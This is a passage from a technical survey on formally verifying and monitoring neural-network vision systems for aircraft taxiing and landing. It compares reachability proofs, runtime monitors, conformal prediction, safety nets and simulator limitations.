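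Katz and colleagues proved two properties this way. The first is that the aircraft never goes more than 10 m from the centreline, and so stays on the runway, from any starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. In the undecided cells, the aircraft is near the runway's edge and pointing outwards, and it probably has no time to turn back.

The second property is that the aircraft moves towards the centre. For an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank for 16 seconds and then stopped changing. Once a step leaves the set of cells unchanged, every later step does too, so the aircraft stays in that small region from then on. When Cai and colleagues reran the method from the same starting set, the reachable set took 22 seconds to stop changing, so the time seems to depend on how the calculation is set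 up.

The method improves on random testing because its proof covers every sequence of allowed values for the latent variables, including errors that persist for the whole run as well as brief ones. It also covers some sequences that can't happen, such as a dash that appears and disappears at random.

### How much does the generator leave out?

The proof says nothing about images that the generator cannot produce. To estimate how many real images this excludes, Katz and colleagues defined a recall measure. For each training image, a verifier finds the most similar image that the generator can produce at the same position and heading. The distance between the two is

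√(the sum of the squared pixel differences)

The recall is the share of training images for which this distance is below a chosen limit. A distance of 1 equals turning one pixel from white to black. By this measure, the generator that learned by imitation was clearly better than the one that drew only gaps. Its worst match was an image near the edge of the tested range, with the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

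The measure is useful for choosing between generators, but a small distance doesn't make an image safe. Julian and colleagues steered the aircraft off the taxiway with adversarial changes of 0.028 per pixel, which over 128 pixels amount to a distance of only 0.32. An image could therefore count as well covered and still differ from every generated image by enough to make the controller steer wrongly.

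*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* later compared the same simplified generator with held-out X-Plane images and found a typical difference of 0.041 per pixel. If pixels are on the usual scale from 0 to 1, this is larger than the aimed change of 0.028. The generator's errors are not aimed at the controller, so most should do far less harm, but the proof does not limit which way they push the controller.

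The choice of latent range also affects what the proof covers. After their first attempts at verification, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator produced unrealistic images when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1. They reduced the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. Recall hardly fell, so the change was probably harmless. But a developer who trims the range after seeing a proof fail could exclude a real danger from the proof, and should measure recall again after each change.

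In practice, this guarantee is most likely to fail when conditions differ from those in the training images. The images came from one 200 m stretch, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover an afternoon shadow or a crossing runway, the two main causes of failure that Fremont and colleagues found in Boeing's network. The motion model also assumes constant speed and no wind or tyre slip.

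### Making the reachable set smaller

Cai and colleagues kept the generator and improved the calculation. They identified two sources of unnecessary growth in the reachable set.

The first arises within a single step. In any cell, an aircraft that points further right gets a stronger left turn. The original method computes the ranges of heading and steering separately, so it also combines the furthest-right heading with the weakest left turn, a pair that may never occur. Cai and colleagues instead analyse the generator, controller and equations of motion together, which they call composition. Their first attempt, adding the equations as one more network layer, failed because the verifier's early bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they passed 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations becomes infinite. They then used a verifier called nnenum, which tracks which inputs lead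 to which outputs, and replaced the curved equations with straight-line approximations plus an allowance for the error.

The second source is rounding up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues reduce it by unrolling, which means treating two or more steps as one long network and rounding up only at the end. From one starting cell, the original method marked 55 cells as reachable after two steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and composition with unrolling to 25. For the full taxiing problem, the final region near the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 383 with composition and to 240 with both. The aircraft and its controller were the same in all three cases, so the original method overestimated the region by at least 421 cells.

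The rounding is even more damaging when the vehicle moves only a little in each step. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. They divided distance and speed into 100 intervals each, which makes each cell 0.6 m long, and the controller runs 20 times a second. A car moving at less than 0.3 m/s covers less than 1.5 cm per step. But if any part of its range of possible positions crosses into the next cell, the method counts that whole cell as reachable, so the calculated position can advance 0.6 m in one step, equivalent to 12 m/s. As a result, the method can't prove that a car is safe even when it is almost stationary and 60 m from the obstacle.

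*Stochastic World Models* returned to this braking problem and combined several methods. The combined method first simulates many runs from each cell to look for failures. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets forwards from the cell and splits the cell where the result is too loose. Finally, it computes backwards from the collision to show that the forward and backward sets do not overlap.

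| Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one step at a time | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Cai and colleagues, two steps unrolled | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Cai and colleagues, three steps unrolled | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| *Stochastic World Models*, combined methods | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

All but one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left undecided turned out to be safe. An undecided result is therefore weak evidence of danger, at least for this system. The complete analysis took 1,043 hours of graphics processor time, about 1,030 of them for the cells that the earlier method could not decide.

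A developer could also make the proof easier by running the controller more slowly, though this can make the controller slightly worse. When Cai and colleagues updated it at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz, only 3.5% of the cells remained undecided, but simulations found failures in 4.4% more cells because the car reacted later.

### Should the generator allow for variation?

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that latent variables do more harm than good in a proof. The variables have no physical meaning, so it is unclear what range to allow. If the range is wide, the proof must cover images that no camera would take, and the resulting overestimation grows at every step. Their generator has no latent variables and produces only one image for each state.

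They also train the image generator to focus on the pixels that matter to the controller. To find those pixels, they cover part of an image and measure how much the controller's action changes. Errors in those pixels then count more during training. They also penalize the generator when the controller acts differently on the generated image than on the real one. They tested the method on a braking car and three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not on an aircraft. The generated images were closer to the real ones than a GAN's, and the calculated limits on how well the system met its requirement were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower.

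*Stochastic World Models* objects that a generator with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. This objection seems decisive for sensor noise and weather. In the taxiing task, the same crosstrack error and heading can occur with either a dash or a gap in the centerline, and a generator limited to one image will produce something in between.

Training the generator with the controller it will be used to check also carries some risk. Geng and colleagues found that if the penalty for different actions is too large, the generator fits the controller instead of the camera, so they keep the penalty small. The generator in *Stochastic World Models* is trained without the controller.

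That generator keeps latent variables but ties them to physical quantities such as lighting. A proof then yields a statement an engineer can check, such as that the car stops safely at any brightness within a stated range. On the taxiing images, a version with 50,000 adjustable constants was more accurate than the simplified generator of Katz and colleagues, which has 232,000. The study did not produce a new taxiing proof, but it used the generator to analyse the braking problem with colour images and settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours of computing. No formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces, and all the study's images came from simulators.

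### How hard is the taxiing network for current verifiers?

The 2026 verifier competition reported by Ladner and colleagues included the joined taxiing network. Each question was whether the network's output stayed within a given margin of a linear formula throughout a small region of positions, headings and latent variables. Of the 12 tools listed for this test, nine answered all 60 questions, proving the property in 59 cases and finding a counterexample in one.

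For networks of this size, answering questions about the network alone is no longer the main difficulty. The braking results show that the computationally demanding part is working out where the aircraft goes after many steps, which the competition did not cover. However, a linear formula with a proven margin of error can replace the network in a calculation of the path, which is why the researchers who proposed the test wanted the questions about the network answered.

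The competition also showed that verifiers make mistakes. Across all its tests, the organisers penalised nnenum 58 times for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, once. None of nnenum's penalties came from the taxiing questions, and Cai and colleagues used an earlier version of nnenum. Still, an error in the verifier could make a proof invalid. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring each tool to output a proof that separate software can check.

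### Geometry instead of training

A runway is flat and its dimensions are known, so geometry can predict where its outline appears in an image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses this to verify landing. It writes the equations of a camera as a network whose constants come from geometry instead of training, and joins that network to the controller so that a standard verifier can check the two together. Geng and colleagues consider such methods well suited to structured scenes like runways and road lanes, but not to more varied surroundings.

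*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) applies the same idea to the perception network alone. The shape to be recognised is a set of flat polygons, such as a runway marking or a traffic sign. For a given pose (the camera's position and orientation), the formula first calculates where each corner falls in the image. It then checks whether each pixel is inside a polygon, meaning that it lies on the same side of every edge when the edges are followed in order around the polygon. The result is a black-and-white image of the shape.

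These images train a network to estimate the pose, and they also provide a limit on its error. Santa Cruz and colleagues test the network on a regular grid of poses. Any real pose is close to one on the grid, so its image is similar and the network's estimate can't be very different. In simplified notation, the limit is

error ≤ (h + q) × (A × B + 1) + ε

Here h is the spacing of the grid and ε is the largest error found on it. A is the most the image can change per unit of camera movement, and B is the most the estimate can change per unit of image change. The term q is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. It is needed because pixels are either black or white, so a small movement may not change the image.

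The position error is at most 0.6 m anywhere in the region if the spacing is 0.05 m, q is 0.05 m, A × B is 3 and the largest grid error is 0.2 m. The grid covers six variables, so testing even 20 values of each requires 64 million images.

This guarantee limits the error in the estimate, not the aircraft's path. In the well-damped taxiing model, an aircraft that starts on the line and has perfect heading estimates stays within about 0.6 m of the line if the error in its position estimate is at most 0.6 m.

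The conditions are harder to meet for landing. The whole shape has to be visible, which excludes the last moments before touchdown. At long distances, a single pixel can correspond to hundreds of metres, so q becomes large, and no network can distinguish poses that give identical images. The guarantee is therefore most useful at intermediate distances.

The proof also depends on a correctly calibrated camera and on earlier software that turns the camera picture into a clean black-and-white outline. A shadow or a patch of glare on the runway would disrupt that software. Santa Cruz and colleagues extended the method to scenes with other objects in view and tested it on real images of a traffic sign, taken with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete pictures.

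### Limits and probabilities instead of images

Some proofs describe only the perception network's mistakes, without modelling images. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) uses the safety requirement to work out, for each true state, a set of estimates that the rest of the system can tolerate. It proves that the vehicle is safe as long as every estimate stays in its set, then measures how often the real network's estimates do so. Its examples are a lane-following car and a farm robot.

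In the taxiing model, an aircraft that starts on the line and has perfect heading estimates can be proved to stay within Boeing's 1.5 m limit if the error in its position estimates never exceeds about 1.48 m. The proof does not depend on any images, but it requires every estimate to meet this condition. Suppose tests show that 99.9% of estimates do. At ten images a second, if the errors are independent, about 45% of one-minute runs will contain at least one estimate that does not. Most of those runs would still be safe, because a single bad estimate moves the aircraft very little, but the proof does not cover them. The bad estimates are more dangerous if they come from one place, such as a runway crossing, because they then follow one another.

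*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a study of Boeing's taxiing network, replaces the fixed limit with probabilities. It divides the aircraft's position and heading into a few classes and counts how often the network mistakes one class for another on a set of test images. These counts are used to set the probabilities in a small model of the whole control loop. Software called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the exact chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway in this model, without simulating random runs.

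A toy version has three positions: centre, side and off the taxiway. When the aircraft is in the centre, the network is right 95% of the time, and otherwise the aircraft drifts to the side. At the side, the aircraft steers back to the centre 90% of the time and stays there 8% of the time. In the remaining 2% of cases, the network outputs the wrong side and the aircraft steers off the taxiway. Starting in the centre, the chance of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps is about 2.9%.

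The 2% might come from two mistakes in 100 test images. With so few images, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 7%, and the chance of leaving the taxiway from about 0.4% to 10%. The study therefore calculates confidence intervals for its probabilities as well as single values.

More test images narrow the interval, but they don't correct the assumption that each mistake is independent of the last. Watson and colleagues use separate error tables for light and dark conditions, which deals with much of this problem. The counts must also come from images like those the aircraft will encounter, and a change of runway, season or camera can make the counts wrong.

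### Adding sensor noise to the proof

None of the proofs based on a trained generator includes independent noise in each pixel. Katz and colleagues named it as future work. *Stochastic World Models* deliberately gives its generator no noise input, and Geng and colleagues allow no variation at all. The two approaches that describe perception errors directly include noise only if the test images contained it, and X-Plane adds no noise to its images.

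The method of Katz and colleagues could in principle include noise by letting every pixel of the generated image change by up to δ before the image reaches the controller. The steering range in each cell would widen, and the rest of the calculation would stay the same. But the joined network would have 132 inputs instead of four, so dividing the inputs into small pieces would no longer work well.

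The required δ can be estimated from the earlier noise figures. If the camera's noise has a standard deviation of σ, shrinking the image lowers the contrast of a thin line by about 1.95σ and leaves a random error of 0.25σ. Allowing six standard deviations for the random error brings the total change to about 3.5σ. That is 0.017 in good light, where σ is 0.005, and 0.19 in dim light, where σ is 0.055.

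A proof for good light may be possible, since the search by Julian and colleagues found no failure at a δ of 0.020, though with slightly different steering gains. A proof for dim light is almost certainly impossible with this network, because the δ of 0.19 is nearly seven times the value at which that search first found a failure. A statistical guarantee is more realistic for dim light.

The geometric method of Santa Cruz and colleagues allows for noise by limiting how far the black-and-white image may differ from the ideal one. Suppose a painted line is 0.4 brighter than the tarmac and software sets the threshold between black and white halfway between them. Noise then has to change a pixel's brightness by at least 0.2 to flip its colour. This practically never happens in good light, but in dim light it happens to about ten pixels in an image of 360 by 200, so the limit would have to allow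 for at least that many. The hard edge of a shadow across the line could change hundreds of neighbouring pixels at once.

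## Can the system notice in flight that its vision has failed?

Tests and proofs before a flight cover only the conditions that engineers thought of, so many designs also check the network while it is working, which is called runtime assurance. A runtime monitor checks the camera images, the network or the aircraft's movement, and when it detects a problem it hands control to a backup that is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The backup may steer using another sensor, slow the aircraft down or stop it. Any unknown faults in the network do no harm as long as the monitor detects them in time and the backup works.

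### How early must the alarm come?

Suppose a taxiing aircraft is 5 m from the edge of the runway and a failed network lets it roll straight outwards. At speed v and an angle θ away from the centreline, it reaches the edge after 5/(v sin θ) seconds. If the backup brakes with deceleration a and keeps the same heading, the aircraft still covers v²/(2a) before it stops, which is the distance it would cover in v/(2a) seconds at full speed. The latest useful alarm therefore comes at

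t = 5/(v sin θ) − v/(2a)

With gentle braking of 1 m/s², this gives:

| Speed | Angle away from the centreline | Time to the edge | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5° | 11.5 s | 9.0 s |
| 5 m/s | 10° | 5.8 s | 3.3 s |
| 5 m/s | 20° | 2.9 s | 0.4 s |
| 2.5 m/s | 20° | 5.8 s | 4.6 s |

If the camera takes one image a second and the monitor waits for three suspect images in a row, the alarm can come three seconds after the network fails. That is barely soon enough at 10 degrees and much too late at 20. Slowing down early helps a great deal, as the last row shows.

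A backup that knows the aircraft's true position can steer back instead of braking. In the linear taxiing model, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees outwards needs less than half a metre of sideways room to turn back, so the alarm can come as late as 5.3 seconds. Boeing's limit of 1.5 m from the centreline leaves far less room. An aircraft on the centreline, pointing 10 degrees outwards, passes it after 1.7 seconds, and braking would be too late even with an instant alarm.

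A landing aircraft can't stop, so its backup is usually a go-around, in which it climbs away for another attempt. An airliner approaching at 70 m/s on a 3-degree path descends 3.7 metres per second. From a height of 60 m, it has about 16 seconds to detect a vision failure, minus the time it needs to stop descending.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor can miss a wrong output or raise a false alarm over a correct one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* measured both for a network that draws a box around the runway in landing images. It compared three monitors:

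- An operating-conditions monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and checks that they are within the range the system was designed for.
- An input monitor measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- An internal-feature monitor looks at the values the network computes just before its output. It rejects a detection if these values lie outside the ranges seen in correct detections during training.

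The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The network was wrong on 20% of them, under a fairly strict standard for how well the box had to fit. The study reports its results as shares of all images. The table converts these so that missed alarms are a share of the network's wrong outputs and false alarms are a share of its correct ones.

| Images | Monitor | Missed alarms | False alarms |
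|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Operating conditions | 77% | 20% |
| Undisturbed | Input | 80% | 19% |
| Undisturbed | Internal features | 80% | 8% |
| Undisturbed | All three together | 52% | 39% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | Input | 0% | 99.7% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | Internal features | 88% | 17% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | Input | 0% | 100% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | Internal features | 94% | 46% |

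On undisturbed images, the monitors caught largely different errors, so combining them helped, but the combination still missed half the errors and rejected over a third of the correct outputs. The study concludes that this is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

The input monitor missed no errors under noise only because it rejected almost every noisy image. The network still found the runway in 68% of the images with mild noise, so under noise a system with this monitor would be safe but almost never available. The same monitor missed 85% of the errors under a medium level of frosted blur, apparently because the blur leaves the monitor's four measurements close to normal.

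The internal-feature monitor did worse than chance under noise. At the strongest level, it rejected 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. One likely reason is that it examines the features of each detected box. If noise hides the runway so well that the network draws no box, the monitor has nothing to examine and accepts the image. A landing system would detect a missing box without a special monitor, so the results in practice may be better than those in the table.

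These rates apply to single images. With an 8% false-alarm rate and ten images a second, a false alarm would occur about once a second. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to one every three or four minutes if the images were independent. But the monitor catches only 20% of errors, so after the network failed, three alarms in a row would take 15 seconds on average. In the taxiing example, the aircraft would be off the runway by then. Real errors last for many images, so some failures would trigger the alarm at once and others would never trigger it.

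### Predicted uncertainty and a check borrowed from satellite navigation

A network can also estimate how uncertain its own output is. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to output a position and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the runway's four corners. For a coordinate with error e, the standard training penalty for Gaussian errors is, apart from a constant,

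½(e/σ)² + ln σ

If the error is 1 pixel, the penalty is 0.5 for σ = 1, about 0.8 for σ = 2 and about 1.3 for σ = 0.5. The penalty is therefore lowest when σ matches the typical size of the network's errors, and it rises more when σ is too small than when σ is too large by the same factor.

Such estimates are calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as predicted. For example, 68% of errors should be smaller than one standard deviation (σ). The corner estimates were off by 0.8 pixels on average, and a typical σ was about 1 pixel. The network was slightly overconfident, so Valentin and colleagues suggest widening each σ by about 20%. If every σ were 20% too small, only about 58% of errors would be within one σ.

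This calibration may not hold on a new runway, because the study seems to have split its images into training and validation sets at random. Images of the same runway are so similar that a random split leaks information between the sets, so the comparison of monitors above kept each runway entirely in one set. Calibration is also weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions, in which a network can be confidently wrong.

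For that reason, the landing system adds a check adapted from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. A receiver that gets more signals than it needs to find its position can test whether they agree. Four runway corners give eight coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so two spare measurements remain for the test:

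1. The network estimates the corners and their standard deviations.
2. Software finds the camera position and orientation that fit the corners best.
3. It calculates where the known runway corners would appear from there.
4. It divides each remaining difference by its σ and adds up the squares, with a correction for the fitting.
5. It raises an alarm if the sum is too large.

If the errors are Gaussian and the σ values are right, the sum exceeds a threshold T with probability exp(−T/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. If every σ is 20% too small, the sum is 56% too large, and false alarms become about twelve times as common.

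On undisturbed validation images, the sums closely followed the expected distribution. The researchers then moved the far end of the runway 184 m from its true place in the same images, imitating an error the network sometimes makes. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. The researchers did not report missed-alarm or false-alarm rates or test smaller errors. The sum grows roughly with the square of the error, so an 18 m error would contribute only about a hundredth as much and could easily go undetected.

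The check can only find corner errors that no real camera position would produce. If all four corners shift ten pixels to the left, the runway looks almost exactly as it would from a camera that has turned slightly, so the fit is nearly perfect and the check raises no alarm. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and fails completely if they are perfectly correlated. It is therefore better suited to pixel noise that affects each corner separately than to a disturbance that shifts the whole runway.

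### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a stated probability of being wide enough, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applied it to the box that a network draws around the runway. The aim is that

P(the enlarged box contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the acceptable probability of error. The method uses n calibration images with known runway positions. For each of the box's four sides, it measures how far the predicted side falls short of the true one and sorts these shortfalls by size. It then moves that side outwards by the shortfall whose rank is (1 − α/4)(n + 1), rounded up. Dividing α by four allows each side a quarter of the total error. With α = 0.3 and 999 calibration images, the margin for each side is the 925th smallest of its shortfalls.

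The study used α = 0.3, so the target was 70%. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the network and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a share of the box's size. The sides moved outwards by an average of 7 to 12 pixels. The boxes had to be enlarged because the two networks' original boxes scored about 97% and 98% on a standard measure of detection, but only about 1% when they also had to contain the whole runway.

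An error rate of up to 30% is far too high for landing. A 99.9% target would require at least 3,999 calibration images, but the study's whole test set has only 2,315. The margins would also be larger because they would depend on the rarest errors.

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Noise can break this assumption. If all the calibration images are clear and the aircraft then flies at dusk, the errors may be much larger than they were during calibration. A margin fixed in pixels does not grow with the errors, so it gives no warning.

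Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all conditions. Suppose one flight in ten is at dusk, when the box contains the runway only 30% of the time, compared with 80% on other flights. Overall coverage is 75%, which meets the target, but the system is unreliable on every dusk approach.

### Looking for the runway inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify what a network's internal values represent. Valentin and colleagues used it in their May 2026 landing study to check whether the network had detected runway features before it estimated the corners. Their network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. Software then approximates each description as a combination of at most eight patterns from a dictionary of 512.

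The researchers separated patterns related to the task, which they called content, from those related to the style of the image. Their training images came from a flight simulator and three satellite-image services, which show the same kind of scene with different colours and textures. They classed a pattern as content if it was about equally common in all four sources, and as style if it was concentrated in some of them. Content patterns mostly responded to features such as runway edges, threshold markings and the horizon. The network's final step placed 82% of its weight on content patterns.

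The share of weight a network places on content is weak evidence that the network is good. A second version, trained without pretraining on other images, placed 80% of its weight on content, yet its average corner error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the pretrained version. The classification could also be wrong if all four sources share an irrelevant feature. The paper gives clear skies as an example.

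The monitor treats the output as unreliable by default, and each relevant pattern it finds can only raise the trust score. It needs only 34 of the 512 patterns. In a test of distinguishing image crops that contained a runway from crops with all four runway corners out of view, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen runway crop had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen crop without one.

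The paper does not set an alarm threshold, so it reports no missed-alarm or false-alarm rate. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 would mean that a threshold with 1% false alarms missed 44% of the crops without a runway. The test also added no noise to the images. The monitor may accept a noisy image because enough of the runway is recognisable, even though the network places the runway's corners several pixels off. Such small errors are harder to detect than a missing runway.

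### Predicting that the aircraft will leave the runway

Most perception errors are harmless because the aircraft corrects them in the next few seconds. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a detector to recognise images after which the taxiing aircraft would leave the runway, regardless of the size of the perception error. They labelled the images using their offline map of the states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within ten seconds.

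The researchers trained the detector, itself a neural network, on 240,000 simulated images of three airports in the morning and at night. They tested it on 120,000 evening images of the same airports and two new ones. They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, calibrating it only on images that lead to failure and aiming to miss at most 0.5% of them. The table gives averages over the five airports, under clear and overcast skies.

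| Threshold | Missed alarms | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Not calibrated | 2.0% | 94.3% |
| Calibrated on the training conditions | 0.8% | 89.8% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 0.5% | 87.3% |

The second row misses the target because evening images and images from new airports are not exchangeable with the calibration images. At Newark, one of the new airports, the detector missed 1.9% of failures under a clear sky, nearly four times the target. Using images from the test conditions fixed most of this, but someone would have to collect and label such images before an aircraft could rely on them.

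The study reports no false-alarm rate, but its accuracy figures put a lower limit on it. At San Francisco, the other new airport, the calibrated detector missed almost no unsafe images but classified only 72% of the clear-sky images correctly. Nearly all its mistakes must have been false alarms, so it rejected at least 28% of the safe images.

Two simpler approaches worked less well. Chakraborty and colleagues found that thresholds on the perception error flagged some harmless states and missed some dangerous ones, in which a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. They also trained five copies of the taxiing network from different random starting points and treated disagreement as a warning, but in some dangerous states the copies all gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

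When the detector raises an alarm, the aircraft needs a backup, and the study tried two. One replaces the network's position and heading estimates with satellite-based ones. This made the set of unsafe starting states much smaller. However, the simulated satellite errors were independent from moment to moment, with standard deviations of 1 m for position and 1 degree for heading. Real satellite errors often drift slowly and would push the aircraft further off the line.

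The other backup reduces the speed by 0.01 m/s for every suspect image. It cut the unsafe share of starting states from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. The slow braking may explain why so many unsafe states remained. At the complete system's maximum rate of 25 images a second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees outwards would move almost 9 m sideways in that distance. Firmer braking would probably prevent more failures, but it would also make each false alarm more disruptive.

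### Safety nets

A safety net records in advance every input on which the network is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) applies this method to two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. A very large table already contains the correct advice for each situation, and neural networks replace most of it to save memory. After training, software runs the networks on every input in the table and stores the correct answer in a smaller table wherever they give a wrong one. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't listed.

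| System | Inputs the networks answer correctly | Size of networks and table |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal manoeuvres | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical manoeuvres | 97.77% | 222.8 MiB |

The paper estimates that a system using only the full table would need at least 4 GiB. A safety net prevents all missed and false alarms on the listed inputs, and even a poor network gives correct answers if the table of exceptions is large enough.

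The method can be used if the inputs form a finite list, the correct output for each is known, and the table of exceptions fits in the aircraft's memory. The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest listed input, and the paper leaves a guarantee for the values in between to future work. A full-scale collision avoidance system would also have far more inputs than these simplified systems.

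Camera images meet none of these conditions. Even the Stanford taxiing image, with 128 pixels and 256 grey levels each, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, and no table lists the correct position for each. A safety net could cover a later network that turns position estimates into commands, but it would not detect an error in the estimates. If noise shifted the estimate 3 m from the aircraft's true position, the safety net would still return the correct command for the estimated position.

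### Can one disturbance defeat both the network and its monitor?

The strongest reason to doubt most of these monitors is that they depend on the same image as the network, so one disturbance can defeat both. Suppose the network fails on one run in 1,000 and the monitor misses one failure in 100. If the two failed independently, they would fail together on one run in 100,000. If a tenth of the network's failures came from disturbances that also defeat the monitor, and the monitor still missed one in 100 of the rest, they would fail together on about one run in 9,000, or 11 times as often.

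The experiments suggest that vision networks and their monitors often fail together. Pixel noise disabled both the runway detector and the monitor of its internal features, and five taxiing networks gave the same wrong position. Yellow lines on a test runway caused problems for both the taxiing network and the detector built by Chakraborty and colleagues, because no training runway had yellow lines.

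Using different sensors addresses this directly. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes an early example, which Collins Aerospace built around Boeing's taxiing system. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without a neural network:

- The satellite monitor adds up the sideways speed measured by the satellite receiver.
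- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and takes over if the other two are unavailable.

A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. Another component predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, and the system uses the result to decide when the network can resume control after an intervention.

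To test the system, the developers used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. Cofer reports that the system kept the aircraft safe despite these defects, but gives no alarm rates. Both tests involved faults in the network's training, so they don't show how the system handles a noisy or failing camera.

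The three monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor depends on camera images, so glare or heavy noise could cause errors in both it and the network. The satellite monitor estimates position by adding up speeds, so it drifts. A steady error of 0.05 m/s becomes 3 m in a minute, and the system corrects this drift using the vision monitor's estimate. The inertial monitor takes its starting position from one of the other two. If a shadow causes an error in the vision monitor's estimate during a correction, that error can spread to all three. A developer could reduce this risk by rejecting any correction larger than the expected drift.

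Independent sensors protect against image disturbances better than another check on the same image does. Satellite receivers and accelerometers can fail too, for example when a building blocks the satellite signals, but they are much less likely than a second image check to fail at the same time as the camera.

A monitor's accuracy limits how tight a boundary it can protect. Suppose its position error has a standard deviation of 1 m. An alarm at 7 m from the centreline leaves three standard deviations before the runway's edge at 10 m. The same margin is impossible with Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, because the alarm would have to sound even when the aircraft is exactly on the centreline.

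## Do simulator results hold for a real camera on a real aircraft?

Simulators can reveal that a vision system has a weakness, but they are poor at predicting how often it will fail in flight. Most of the evidence on taxiing comes from the X-Plane simulator, and recent work still relies on it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft onto the centreline after touchdown. The report is for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it uses the images Stanford made in X-Plane. A network trained on all four of the dataset's conditions had an average squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. X-Plane adds no sensor noise, so the night images lack one of the main difficulties a real camera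 would have in the dark.

### What a simulator leaves out

Flight simulators render scenes for people to look at, so an image can be good enough for a pilot in training and still differ from what a camera on a wing would record.

| Omitted or simplified | Why results can be too favourable | Why results can be too harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Images stay clean in dim light | Testers may add strong noise to every image, including bright ones |
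| Exposure control | Sunlit and shaded tarmac both stay visible, where a real camera might lose one of them | A real camera can lengthen its exposure at dusk, while the rendered scene just gets darker |
| Dirt and drops on the lens | The view is always clear | Simulated drops may be sharp, while real ones are out of focus |
| Vibration | Nothing smears | Simulated blur may assume a longer exposure than the camera uses |
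| Glare | Low sun does not wash out the runway | Artificial lens flare may be stronger than the real lens produces |
| Surface wear | Paint is complete and evenly bright | Real tarmac has joints and cracks that may help a network |

Small effects such as camera vibration can matter at long range. If a camera with 1,024 pixels across a 60-degree view shakes by 0.1 degrees either way 50 times a second, it can turn by 0.14 degrees during a 5-millisecond exposure. This smears the runway's corners over about two pixels. Corner errors of that size can shift a distant aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, but the actual error may be smaller because a network can often find the middle of a smear.

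Simulator tests also miss faults unrelated to the camera image. The simulated runway usually has exactly the dimensions that the software assumes, and the test computer is usually fast enough. On the Florida test flights described below, the runway had different dimensions and the computer was too slow.

Engineers can make simulator images more like real ones by imitating a particular camera. Acubed set X-Plane to match the resolution and lens of the camera on Airbus's test aircraft, then used extra software to imitate the camera's exposure control and the way it overexposes bright areas.

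### Fitting a noise model to a real camera

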